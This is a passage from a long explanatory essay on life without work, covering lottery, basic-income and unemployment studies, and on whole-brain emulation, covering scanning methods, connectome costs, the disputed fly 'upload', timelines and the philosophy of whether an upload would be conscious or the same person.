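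Some things fall between these because only one particular person can do them. The Independent gives Bostrom's examples of caring for someone you love and making a gift by hand, which he calls "sociocultural entanglement". A robot could knit a better scarf than the recipient's daughter, but the scarf wouldn't be from her. Some human effort therefore remains necessary, for the same reason that human attention stays scarce. This seems the strongest of Bostrom's answers because it relies on what people already want from one another. His other suggestions include games and what he calls artificial purpose, where someone adopts a hard goal, or lets an AI set one, for the sake of pursuing it.

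In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander doubts that sport would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could predict exactly what a weightlifter would lift in two years from his genes and training, there would be little reason to hold the contest. Chess has thrived for decades after Deep Blue, so being worse than a machine doesn't seem to spoil a game, but nobody can yet predict reliably who will win between two well-matched people. Alexander also finds some of Bostrom's devices gimmicky, such as a person pledging to be sad unless somebody else climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to rescue. He prefers Bostrom's passing idea of zones where utopia doesn't apply and a climber who falls really dies, though he asks whether such a person should be able to call for help. Hammerton's more basic complaint is that Bostrom shows great pleasures might make up for a loss of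 meaning, but gives no way to weigh one against the other.

### Evidence from people who stop working

Researchers have studied people who receive money without working for it and people who lose their jobs, but never a whole society in which nobody needs one.

Winning the lottery is the closest comparison to receiving Musk's universal high income. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players between 5 and 22 years after a draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect had not faded after a decade, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. Few winners stopped working altogether. An earlier study by Cesarini and colleagues found that annual earnings fell by about 1 percent of the prize, or roughly $10,000 a year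 for a $1 million prize. But a prize also makes winners richer relative to their neighbours. If everybody won, the money would meet Keynes's absolute needs without raising anyone's rank.

Altman helped to fund the largest American trial of a guaranteed income, which gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment worked one to two hours less a week than the others and spent more time on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement had gone by the second. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years. They rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group, although fewer than a third of them answered the survey. Both payments were temporary and too small to live on comfortably, so recipients still had reason to keep an eye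 on the job market.

Alaska has paid nearly every resident a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. This is the best evidence on a payment that is both permanent and universal, but the payments are too small to show much about life without wages.

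Studies of unemployment are much gloomier. When the textile factory at Marienthal in Austria closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that residents borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more free time. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34 percent of unemployed people and 16 percent of those with jobs. But unemployed people are also usually poorer, and often ashamed. German data show that long-term unemployed people become more satisfied when they reach retirement age. Their days hardly change, but others no longer expect them to work. In a society where nobody worked, that shame would presumably disappear.

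Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of work and money in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some received a weekly payment, some received the same amount for doing a job, and a control group received neither. The job improved well-being far more than the cash alone, and 66 percent of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This is strong evidence that work can matter for reasons other than income. The effect may be smaller in a rich society with Bostrom's clubs, games and concerts, since a refugee camp offers little to do besides work.

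In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind explains why it matters for policy whether work provides meaning as well as income. If work provides only income, a government can replace that income with cash. If it also provides meaning that nothing else can, there is a case for guaranteeing jobs. But a state that guaranteed jobs would be taking sides on what makes a good life, which liberal governments are supposed to leave to their citizens.

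A small amount of work may be enough to protect mental health. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) followed about 71,000 people in Britain and found that moving from no job to one of eight hours a week or less cut the risk of mental health problems by about 30 percent. Longer hours brought no further gain. Keynes's three-hour shifts would make a fifteen-hour week, nearly twice as long as those jobs. But people who found short jobs may already have been recovering. Their employers also needed the work done, and a job that the government invents to keep someone content may help him less once he knows why he has it.

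## Can a human brain be copied into a computer?

Moravec's patient, Hanson's lawyer and Karnofsky's digital people can exist only if somebody can copy a working human brain. Nobody has yet copied the nervous system of a worm with 300 neurons, although biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom turned the idea into an engineering plan in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They distinguished emulation, which has to produce the same results as the original through the same chain of causes, from simulation, which can produce them by any method. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the field's progress since the roadmap, illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if her sister asked about a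 childhood holiday that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would remember the holiday or find that it had forgotten it.

Researchers disagree about how closely a copy's internal workings must match the brain's. Some think a model of each neuron would be enough, while others would include individual molecules. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving and reviving people, describes a further dispute over whether any computer would do, or only one whose parts physically affect one another as neurons do. That dispute is largely about whether the copy would have experiences, so it wouldn't matter to an employer who only wanted the copy to draft contracts.

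### From a preserved brain to a running model

The procedure has six steps:

1. Preserve the brain, so that its structure stops changing.
2. Cut it into very thin slices, or make the tissue swell until its smallest parts are large enough to see.
3. Take microscope images of all of it.
4. Trace every neuron through the images and find its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. The result is a connectome, or wiring map.
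5. Work out how each neuron and synapse behaves, and write equations for it.
6. Run the equations on a computer, connected to a real or simulated body.

According to *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying*, technicians can preserve a brain by cooling it below −130 °C so that it turns into a glass, by treating it with aldehydes, chemicals that link its molecules into a gel, or by doing both. Both methods stop all brain activity, so they can save a person's memories only if the memories are stored in the brain's structure. There is good evidence that long-term memories are. *Structural brain preservation* cites an operation in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops. The patients wake with their memories and personalities largely intact. Short-term memories may not survive preservation, so an upload might not remember the last few minutes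 before the procedure.

Brain tissue deteriorates quickly without blood, so how well a brain is preserved depends partly on what doctors do before the patient dies. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025. They asked about two measures that might protect the brain better, giving anti-clotting drugs before death and starting preservation before the heart stops. Either would make preservation part of medical care for the dying.

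Electron microscopes can resolve synapses, but they need slices a few dozen nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and show little of the tissue's chemistry. Expansion microscopy uses a polymer like the absorbent material in nappies to swell the tissue by up to twenty times in each direction. Ordinary light microscopes can then resolve synapses, and dyes can mark particular molecules. At the maximum expansion, a human brain of 1.2 litres would grow to 8,000 times its volume, or nearly ten cubic metres, so technicians would have to process it in pieces.

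At a resolution of 20 nanometres, the scan would contain about as many points as a map of the whole Earth with one point for every 2-millimetre square. At 10 nanometres, it would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a seventh of the world's estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. Compression has shrunk such images by up to 128 times without spoiling the later tracing. That would reduce the scan of a human brain to about 20 exabytes, which a handful of the largest data centres could hold.

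Tracing has been the slowest step. An axon, the long fibre that carries a neuron's output, appears in 50,000 images for every millimetre of its length if the images are 20 nanometres apart. Software that lost track of it only once in 10,000 images would still make five mistakes per millimetre, and any of them could connect the neuron to the wrong partners. People therefore check the results, which Zanichelli and colleagues estimate takes about 40 hours for the nearby branches of one large neuron in a mouse's cortex. At that rate, a full-time proofreader would finish about 50 such neurons a year. A mouse has 70 million neurons, though most are simpler.

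### The price of a wiring map

The first map of the worm's neurons cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Mapping flies and young fish now costs roughly $100 per neuron. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for a mouse or rat. At that price, proofreading a mouse's brain would cost $70 billion, and proofreading the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $86 trillion, most of what the world produces in a year. For a human map to cost one billion dollars, the total price would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

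The cost of proofreading brain maps is falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a map of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years to make and cost $7 billion to $21 billion to proofread. Two years later Google released PATHFINDER, software that checks whether a traced shape looks like a real neuron. On high-quality images it let proofreaders get through 84 times as much tissue. E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory, makes each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins, so software can match distant fragments of the same cell. The method requires infecting the living brain with engineered viruses, which is routine in mice but would be a serious step for a person hoping to be uploaded.

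Schons now thinks that mapping a mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million, although later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. Multiplying by a thousand, he estimates that the first human brain would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. The number of machines needed may be as much of an obstacle as the money. At current speeds, imaging one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

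### How far the work has got

Zanichelli and colleagues followed five species. In 2025 they stood roughly as follows.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recording of neurons at one time | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete | About half of them | Zigzag crawling, with 136 neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished | Over 70,000, about once a second | Some eye and swimming reflexes |
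| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Whole brain, but too blurred to separate the neurons | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | About 1 million, twice a second | Pieces of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Hundreds | Human-sized networks with guessed wiring |

The human-sized networks are mainly tests of computers. A group at Fudan University in China ran a model of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, the chips used for AI. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The researchers inferred the wiring from brain scans whose smallest unit was a cube 3 millimetres wide, which holds nearly two million neurons on average. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

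The computing power needed for a faithful emulation is still very uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much detail matters. El Capitan, an American supercomputer which performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, is 1,700 times faster than the lowest estimate requires, but nearly 600 billion times too slow for the highest. Schons estimates that, with the simplest model neurons, a mouse's brain would need about 20 modern graphics processors and a human's about 20,000. The chips would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

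*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, identifies the lack of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The equations for even one simple neuron with a few synapses contain hundreds of adjustable numbers, such as how fast it recovers after firing. To set them, modellers need to see what the neuron does in a living animal. Ideally they would record every neuron in the brain for days while the animal behaved normally. No one has recorded 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even for a minute.

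Critics of brain emulation often ask why nobody has emulated an animal as small as the worm. A large part of the answer is that its movement makes its neural activity hard to record. Its head swings about as it crawls, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. One team pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict the activity that would come next. The predictions held up for 20 seconds at most. By the team's scaling figures, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

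In bigger brains, physics limits how many neurons researchers can record. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can follow single neurons only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and electrodes damage whatever they pass through. To catch every signal, researchers would have to measure each neuron about 200 times a second, or 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. The largest mouse recordings capture about 2 million a second. According to the summary, data acquisition has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. If that continued, recordings would cover a whole mouse brain in about 55 years and a human one in about a century. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect it to continue that far, and they think recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible.

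A dead brain is much easier to study because researchers can take as long as they need to examine it under microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn how structure determines behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then apply those findings to human brains that have only been scanned. Step five would then rely on inference rather than measurement. Schons calls this approach speculative and is surprised that so few people are working on it.

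### Why a wiring map is not enough

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it doesn't directly show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Researchers can infer some of this from a good scan. In one part of the mouse's cortex, for example, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

Chemistry is harder to capture. Neurons also release signalling molecules that drift to cells they have no connection with, and the worm alone has more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, one class of these molecules. In 2023 researchers stimulated the neurons in worms' heads one at a time and watched the others respond, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the routes that the wiring suggested, largely because of the signalling molecules. Electron microscopes reveal almost nothing about these molecules. Expansion microscopy can already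 mark more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain, but Schons thinks an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels.

A model that matches a recording of brain activity may still have most of its settings wrong, because different combinations of settings can produce nearly the same activity. Modellers usually address this by switching particular neurons in the brain on or off and checking whether the model predicts what happens.

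A brain learns by changing its connections. Synapses strengthen or weaken within minutes, and over days or weeks neurons grow new branches and lose old ones. A scan records only the results of these changes up to the moment of preservation, not the rules that govern them. A model that included every synapse but none of the rules might have all the original's memories, but it could never form another. Hanson's lawyer could read a contract and perhaps discuss it for a minute or two, but would keep no lasting memory of it. That might be enough for a copy that an employer runs for one hour and then deletes, but not for one that has to handle a case for a year.

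The rules may be easier to obtain than the memories in one respect, since they are probably much the same in everyone. If so, researchers could work them out from animals and donated tissue, then apply them to any brain they scanned. This is still only a hope, because lasting changes take hours or days to develop and involve long chains of chemical reactions, and nobody can yet reliably follow the changing shapes of neurons in a living brain.

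### The fly that a company said it had uploaded

The fruit fly is the best case so far. In 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire published a complete map of an adult female fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The map took 33 person-years of proofreading.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model the same year. Each of its roughly 127,000 neurons adds up the signals it receives, slowly loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The more synapses join two neurons, the more strongly one affects the other, and the chemical that the sending neuron probably uses determines whether it excites or quiets the receiving one. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse, so that a strong taste of sugar would make the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

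The researchers then switched simulated neurons on and off and compared the effects with experiments on real flies. The model was right in 91 percent of 164 predictions. This is impressive because the model had only one adjustable number, which left little room to fit it to the answers. But the tests came mainly from two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae, and the score would be more informative if compared with that of a simpler model. The model also had no body and couldn't learn, and its neurons were silent until stimulated, unlike those in a real brain.

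In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. It released a video of the brain moving a simulated body around a virtual world. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join a published model of the fly's body, a published wiring map and part of the fly's visual system. This method adjusts a neural network by trial and error until it earns a high score, in this case for walking like a fly.

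The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga objected that any random network might walk if someone attached it to the body in this way. Eon hadn't published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its fly was better than that. Shiu partly agreed. He told The Transmitter that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Shiu and four others wrote the 2025 report, which discloses that he owns shares in Eon. The report's minimum standard for an emulation includes connections that change with experience and a full system of chemical signals, and nothing in the video showed that Eon's fly had either.

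### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, tested Turaga's kind of worry directly. They built a simulated network from the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* and made it drive a simulated fly:

1. The fly's body has 148 sensors, which report the angles and movements of its legs and trunk. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons.
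2. The signals spread through the worm's network of 302 neurons. The researchers did not train any of its connections.
3. A separate artificial network read the activity of the worm's motor neurons and turned it into commands for the 42 motors in the fly's six legs. They trained this network by reinforcement learning to imitate recordings of real flies.

The creature walked very realistically, moving its joints and coordinating its legs like a fly. Yet worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in its whole body. All the learning took place in the artificial network at the end. Brunton and colleagues argue that the worm's brain only supplied that network with a rich enough stream of signals, and that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well in its place.

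The editors of *eLife*, which published the work, found the evidence for its basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analysis. The experiment shows that a video of good walking can't establish whether a simulated brain is accurate, because a trained component between brain and body can hide almost any fault in the brain. It doesn't prove that the brain in Eon's fly contributed as little as the sphinx's did. The obvious check is to scramble the wiring and see whether the animal walks worse. Another is to switch off one neuron. Every neuron in Shiu's model represents a real one, so the model's predictions can be tested against a real fly, whereas switching off a neuron in the sphinx gives no prediction about any fly.

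People would be far more tempted to judge a human upload by its behaviour, since the person's friends would simply talk to it. A language model with access to the person's letters and messages might convince them, and a company could sell it as an upload. The friends would do better to ask about things the person never wrote down but somebody else remembers. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a stricter test. Nobody's brain responds in exactly the same way twice, so an emulation should differ from the original by no more than the original varies from one occasion to the next. But that test requires detailed recordings of the living brain, which researchers can't get from a human being.

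### When it might happen

Schons expects a good emulation of a fly or a young fish in three to eight years if someone spends about $100 million. If that works, he suggests a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He thinks his costs could easily be off by a factor of ten, and his dates by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human. The human budget relies on equipment prices falling, because he estimates that a first wiring map would cost $100 billion at today's prices.

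His date is for the first human emulation, which he expects to be generic because modellers will have to combine data from many people to get enough. It would not have any particular person's memories or a profession, so it would not be an upload. Capturing a particular person would be a further step, and he gives no date for that.

Neuroscientists as a group are much more cautious. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them in autumn 2024. Their median guess for the first emulation was about 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human, which is close to Hanson's guess of about a century. Their date for the worm is only slightly earlier than the date Schons gives for people.

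The survey also asked how likely it was that a preserved brain would contain enough information for an emulation, and the median answer was about 40 percent. Such a median can hide a split in opinion. On a similar question, whether anyone could in theory recover at least some long-term memories from a preserved brain, the median was 41 percent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. The field seems divided between people who think it would probably work and people who think it almost certainly wouldn't. About 70 percent of respondents agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections, which is what a scan is best at capturing.

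Only 7 percent of the general neuroscientists and 12 percent of the memory specialists contacted took part in the survey. People interested in the idea were probably more likely to respond, and one author works for the European Biostasis Foundation, a preservation organization. But the survey came before PATHFINDER, and some respondents might now give earlier dates.

### If superintelligence comes first

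Schons dates even a generic human emulation to the late 2040s, so superintelligence may well arrive first, as Karnofsky expected. It could presumably trace neurons, design microscopes and write models very quickly. But it would still have to soak, cut and photograph a real brain, and chemicals take time to spread through tissue. Schons gives this physical work as his main reason for doubting that AI will shorten the whole project as much as it shortens the digital parts.

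By one estimate, even a superintelligence would need about a year. Zanichelli and colleagues assume a year of imaging and calculate that a human scan would produce about 600 terabits of data a second, or 5 after compression. Google has shown that the network inside a data centre can carry 13,000 terabits a second, so the computers could keep up. The limit would be the microscopes, because a scan that takes 30,000 of them a decade would need 300,000 to finish in a year.

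X-ray scanning may not be faster. A group of laboratories in Asia and Australia hopes to scan 0.2 cubic millimetres of brain a second, at a resolution of 300 nanometres. At that rate, a human brain would take ten weeks, but the images would be far too coarse to show synapses. Expanding the tissue fifteenfold in each direction first would make the resolution good enough, but there would be 3,375 times as much to scan. The job would then take about 640 years, so a superintelligence would need about 640 such systems to finish it in a year.

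A year therefore looks optimistic for any existing method, even before counting the time needed to build the machines and learn how to infer behaviour from structure. A superintelligence might invent a much faster scanner or discover that an emulation needs far less detail than people fear. The delay would matter least to people whose brains were already in storage, as long as someone kept the brains cold and still wanted to revive them.

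The result most likely to bring the dates forward is an accurate model of a fish's brain built from a scan alone. Researchers at Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva for two hours, then scanned the same brain. They expected to finish its wiring map in 2026. If they learned from this fish how structure determines behaviour, they could try to model a second fish from its preserved brain alone. If the model predicted how the second fish's neurons had responded in life, including to something only that fish had learned, then a scan would be enough, at least for a small vertebrate, without the recordings that are impossible to make in people. If such attempts kept failing, even with a complete wiring map and hundreds of molecular labels, 2125 would start to look too early.

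## Would an upload be the same person?

Suppose somebody copies Hanson's lawyer into a computer so accurately that her clients notice no change. The upload might have experiences, or it might only behave as if it did. If it does have experiences, it might still be a different person from the lawyer. The two questions need separate answers, since identical twins are both conscious but are different people.

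### Neurons swapped one at a time

Nobody has what the philosopher David Chalmers calls a "consciousness meter" (*Mind Uploading*, 2014), so we can only argue about whether an upload would be conscious. Chalmers is sympathetic to functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the parts are made of.

His main argument, which dates from the 1990s, imagines an engineer who replaces a woman's neurons one at a time with chips. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so she behaves as before and goes on saying that she is conscious. Chalmers considers three things that might happen to her experience:

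- It vanishes all at once when the engineer replaces a particular neuron. He could then replace that neuron in ten smaller steps and ask the same question again. Unless the loss turns out to be gradual after all, a scrap of one cell must make the difference between a full inner life and none.
- It fades. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white, yet she would still describe the colours of a sunset and apparently believe what she said.
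- It stays as it was.

Chalmers finds it so implausible that her experience would suddenly vanish or fade that he concludes she would keep it. He uses a similar argument against the idea that silicon might produce different experiences, such as making tomatoes look blue. If it did, an engineer could install a switch between a neural circuit and its silicon twin and flick it back and forth, and tomatoes would alternate between red and blue without her noticing.

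All this assumes that a chip can match a neuron perfectly, which is false if neurons do something that no computer can calculate. The argument also relies heavily on the idea that losing experience without noticing would be strange, yet people with Anton syndrome are blind and insist that they can see. Chalmers can answer that their brains are damaged, whereas everything in the woman's head works normally.

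Performing Moravec's operation wouldn't settle whether the upload is the same person. The patient would report no difference even if the program felt nothing, because the program copies whatever causes his reports.

### Searle's water pipes

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program can never be enough to produce a mind. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word. Critics replied that a program could instead simulate the neurons of a Chinese speaker. Searle then imagined the man operating a system of water pipes with a valve for every synapse, opening and closing the valves in the order in which the speaker's neurons would fire. He thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

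Searle said a machine would need the same causal powers as a brain to think, though he did not claim that only living cells can have them. He argued that a simulation lacks the powers of the thing it simulates, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet.

Chalmers replies that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend only on organisation, and a good enough simulation will have them. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, add that "simulation" describes how an observer uses a machine, which leaves open what physically happens inside it. They don't think matching behaviour is enough for consciousness. A table with a stored reply to every possible remark could talk just like the lawyer, but nothing inside it would work the way her brain does. They also allow that consciousness might depend on chemistry or electric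 fields. But anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious should be able to say what it lacks, and Searle never identified the power he claims brains have and programs don't.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a patient whose brain is gradually replaced with chips. He thought the patient might go blind during the process and hear his own voice say, against his will, that he saw a red object. But the patient's remaining neurons would fire exactly as they would in someone who saw normally, so his horror would make no difference to anything in his brain. This is hard to reconcile with Searle's view that brain processes cause experience.

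Functionalists have to accept strange consequences too. If only organisation matters, enough water pipes connected in the right way would be conscious, and so perhaps would a crowd of clerks working through the upload's program with pencils. On the lowest estimate, emulating a brain takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. A billion clerks each doing one operation a second would need about twelve days to produce one second of the lawyer's experience.

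### A theory that says what is missing

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that, as a whole, it affects its own states in ways that its parts taken separately do not. Under this theory, a simulated brain lacks that kind of integration. The amount of integration, which Tononi calls Φ (phi), depends on the physical parts and their connections, so changing the program makes little difference.

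An ordinary computer scores very badly. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a defence of the theory, explains that the machine would probably divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it ran. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would "experience next to nothing". Under the theory, an artificial brain, even one made of silicon, would be conscious in the same sense as we are if its physical parts affected one another as neurons do.

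Under the theory, the outcome of Chalmers's operation therefore depends on how the engineer replaces the neurons. If the engineer puts each chip where the neuron was and connects it to the same neighbours, the woman's experience continues. Chalmers also allows a version in which small devices in the brain send their signals by radio to a computer, which does the neurons' work. Her experience would then shrink with each replacement, although she would say and do exactly the same things.

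Tononi must accept that consciousness could fade unnoticed, which Chalmers finds incredible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain, and Tononi agreed that such a grid would be conscious. No one can check the theory by calculating Φ for a whole brain, because there are far too many ways to divide a brain into parts. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) reports Searle's objection to the theory, that information exists only relative to an observer, whereas consciousness does not.

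An upload running on ordinary processors would be conscious if Chalmers is right, but almost certainly not if Tononi is. They would both accept that an upload was conscious if its hardware were built like a brain, but people who think that consciousness requires living cells would not.

### Three views of survival

Even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the lawyer. Chalmers notes that if someone killed him and spared a twin who matched him molecule for molecule, he would still be dead. So the same organisation can't be enough to make someone the same person.

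On the psychological view, a person survives as whoever continues her memories, intentions and character, if the earlier states cause the later ones in the right way. On the bodily view, she survives only as long as her brain or her living body does. Caitlin Lienkaemper, one of six MIT neuroscience researchers whose opinions are collected in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says that she is her body as much as she is her thoughts.

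Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons could move each half of a woman's brain into a new body, and one half is enough to carry on her mental life. If only one transplant worked, she would survive. If both worked, there would be two people, and she can't be identical to both. Yet it seems absurd that a second success would be as bad for her as death. Parfit concluded that she should care whether her psychology continues, not whether exactly one person continues it. He didn't discuss uploading, but his reasoning extends to it easily.

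| View | Scan that destroys the brain | Copy made while the original lives | Slow replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | She survives | Both have a claim, but they can't both be her | She survives |
| Bodily | She dies | The original is her, and the copy is someone new | She dies, at the latest when no living part remains |
| Parfit | As good as survival | What matters continues twice | As good as survival |

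The hardest case for anyone who hopes to be uploaded is a copy made while the original survives. Suppose technicians scan the lawyer without harming her, and she goes home to her husband. It seems natural to say that the upload is not her, however well it remembers the wedding. Chalmers sets out the pessimist's argument that if the upload isn't her while she is alive, destroying her brain can hardly turn it into her.

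Supporters of a "closest continuer" theory argue that an upload can be the same person. They say a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, which is the upload if her living body is gone. But this makes her survival depend on what happens to somebody else. If the technicians thought they had destroyed her brain and she then woke up, the upload would turn out not to be her, though nothing inside it had changed.

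Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat copying as Parfit treats the divided brain. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, has published a similar proposal called "branching identity", in which the person before the scan continues along both branches. The philosopher Wang (2026) disagrees. He argues that an upload's continued existence is pointless if it isn't conscious, and that if it is conscious, its consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". He ties consciousness to the particular conditions in which it exists, so someone who holds the psychological view needn't accept his argument.

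Slow replacement supports the view that an upload would be the same person. If engineers replace 1 percent of a man's brain each month, it is hard to believe that any single replacement kills him. After 100 months his brain is entirely artificial, and if he was the same person after every step, he is the same person at the end. A critic can say that survival comes in degrees and that he gradually died. But the cells in our bodies also replace their molecules over the years, and few people think that this kills us.

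The engineers could then replace the brain's parts faster, in hours, minutes or seconds. Replacing the whole brain at once looks like a further speeding up of the same process, and it differs from a destructive scan mainly in where the new parts go. The pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one plausibly remains the same ship, while one built from scratch to the same plan is a new ship.

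The arguments from copying and from slow replacement lead to opposite conclusions about destructive scanning, so at least one of them must be wrong. Chalmers leans towards optimism that a person would survive destructive scanning, but he would hesitate to undergo it himself. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and sure that it is the safest kind. Unfortunately, every practical plan for copying a brain involves preserving it and cutting it up.

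### When minds join

Suppose the lawyer merges completely with an accountant. The resulting mind remembers both childhoods and has somehow settled their disagreements. It can't be identical to both of them, because they were two people, and if they contributed equally, the psychological view gives no reason to pick one. On the bodily view, both clearly survive if both brains stay alive, but that would comfort very few people if neither could ever have a private thought again.

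Parfit thought survival, unlike identity, could be a matter of degree. An equal merger might preserve a good deal of each person. If the lawyer joined a system with a thousand times as many memories and aims as her own, she would supply about a tenth of a percent of the combined total. Her memories might all remain, but unless the system gave them special weight, they would have little influence on what it did.

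The philosopher Susan Schneider has given the best-known warning about merging with AI. In *Artificial You* (2019), and in a newspaper article the same year that compared merging to suicide, she argued roughly as follows:

1. People who hope to merge usually assume that a person is a pattern of information, like a program, which can move to new hardware.
2. Two machines could run the same pattern, but one person can't be two people. So the pattern alone is not the person.
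3. If a person also needs her continuing brain, then replacing enough of it with chips ends her life, even if the result is conscious and remembers being her.

Nobody knows how much is enough. Someone who bought one improvement after another might therefore die without any single purchase looking dangerous.

Parfit could accept that the pattern is not the person and still deny that the person loses anything important. Chalmers thinks people could survive even a complete redesign of the mind, as long as it happened one component at a time and each stage continued the psychology of the one before. Schneider's argument is strongest when chips replace healthy brain tissue. It is much weaker against an implant that adds to an intact brain, and it does not apply to Altman's friendly chatbot. Kurzweil's plan falls in between, since his extra layers would leave the old cortex in place but might make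 it a very small part of the whole.

Linking a living brain to its upload might also help the upload count as the original. SelfAwarePatterns' *Mind uploading and continuity* discusses a suggestion by Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak that linking two brains could get around the worry about continuity. If one mind experienced both sides of the link, the person might lose only part of herself when her body died, as patients do when surgeons remove half of the brain. The link would need roughly the bandwidth between the brain's two halves, which is far beyond any current implant, and it would not persuade anyone who holds the bodily view.

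### Living too long to stay the same

A successful upload could live for as long as someone maintained the hardware. Wired quotes Vinge as saying his dream in life was "to be a whole lot smarter and live forever", but he added that an exact description of it might sound like many people's idea of hell. He thought a human-sized mind does not have enough depth to use 10,000 years.

In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that a mind whose capacity stayed the same would look more like a "repeating tape loop" than a person after a few thousand years. A mind could avoid this by continuing to grow, but once it had become great enough, it might have little fellow-feeling for the person it used to be. It would contain everything that person was and vastly more.

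Vinge must mean that a mind of fixed size eventually runs out of new kinds of thought, not that it literally loops. Even a mind with only 400 bits of memory could pass through a billion states a second until the last stars burned out without repeating one. Running out may matter less than he supposed, because a mind with limited memory also forgets. If the lawyer could remember only the last 300 years, she might discover the same music every few centuries and love it each time.

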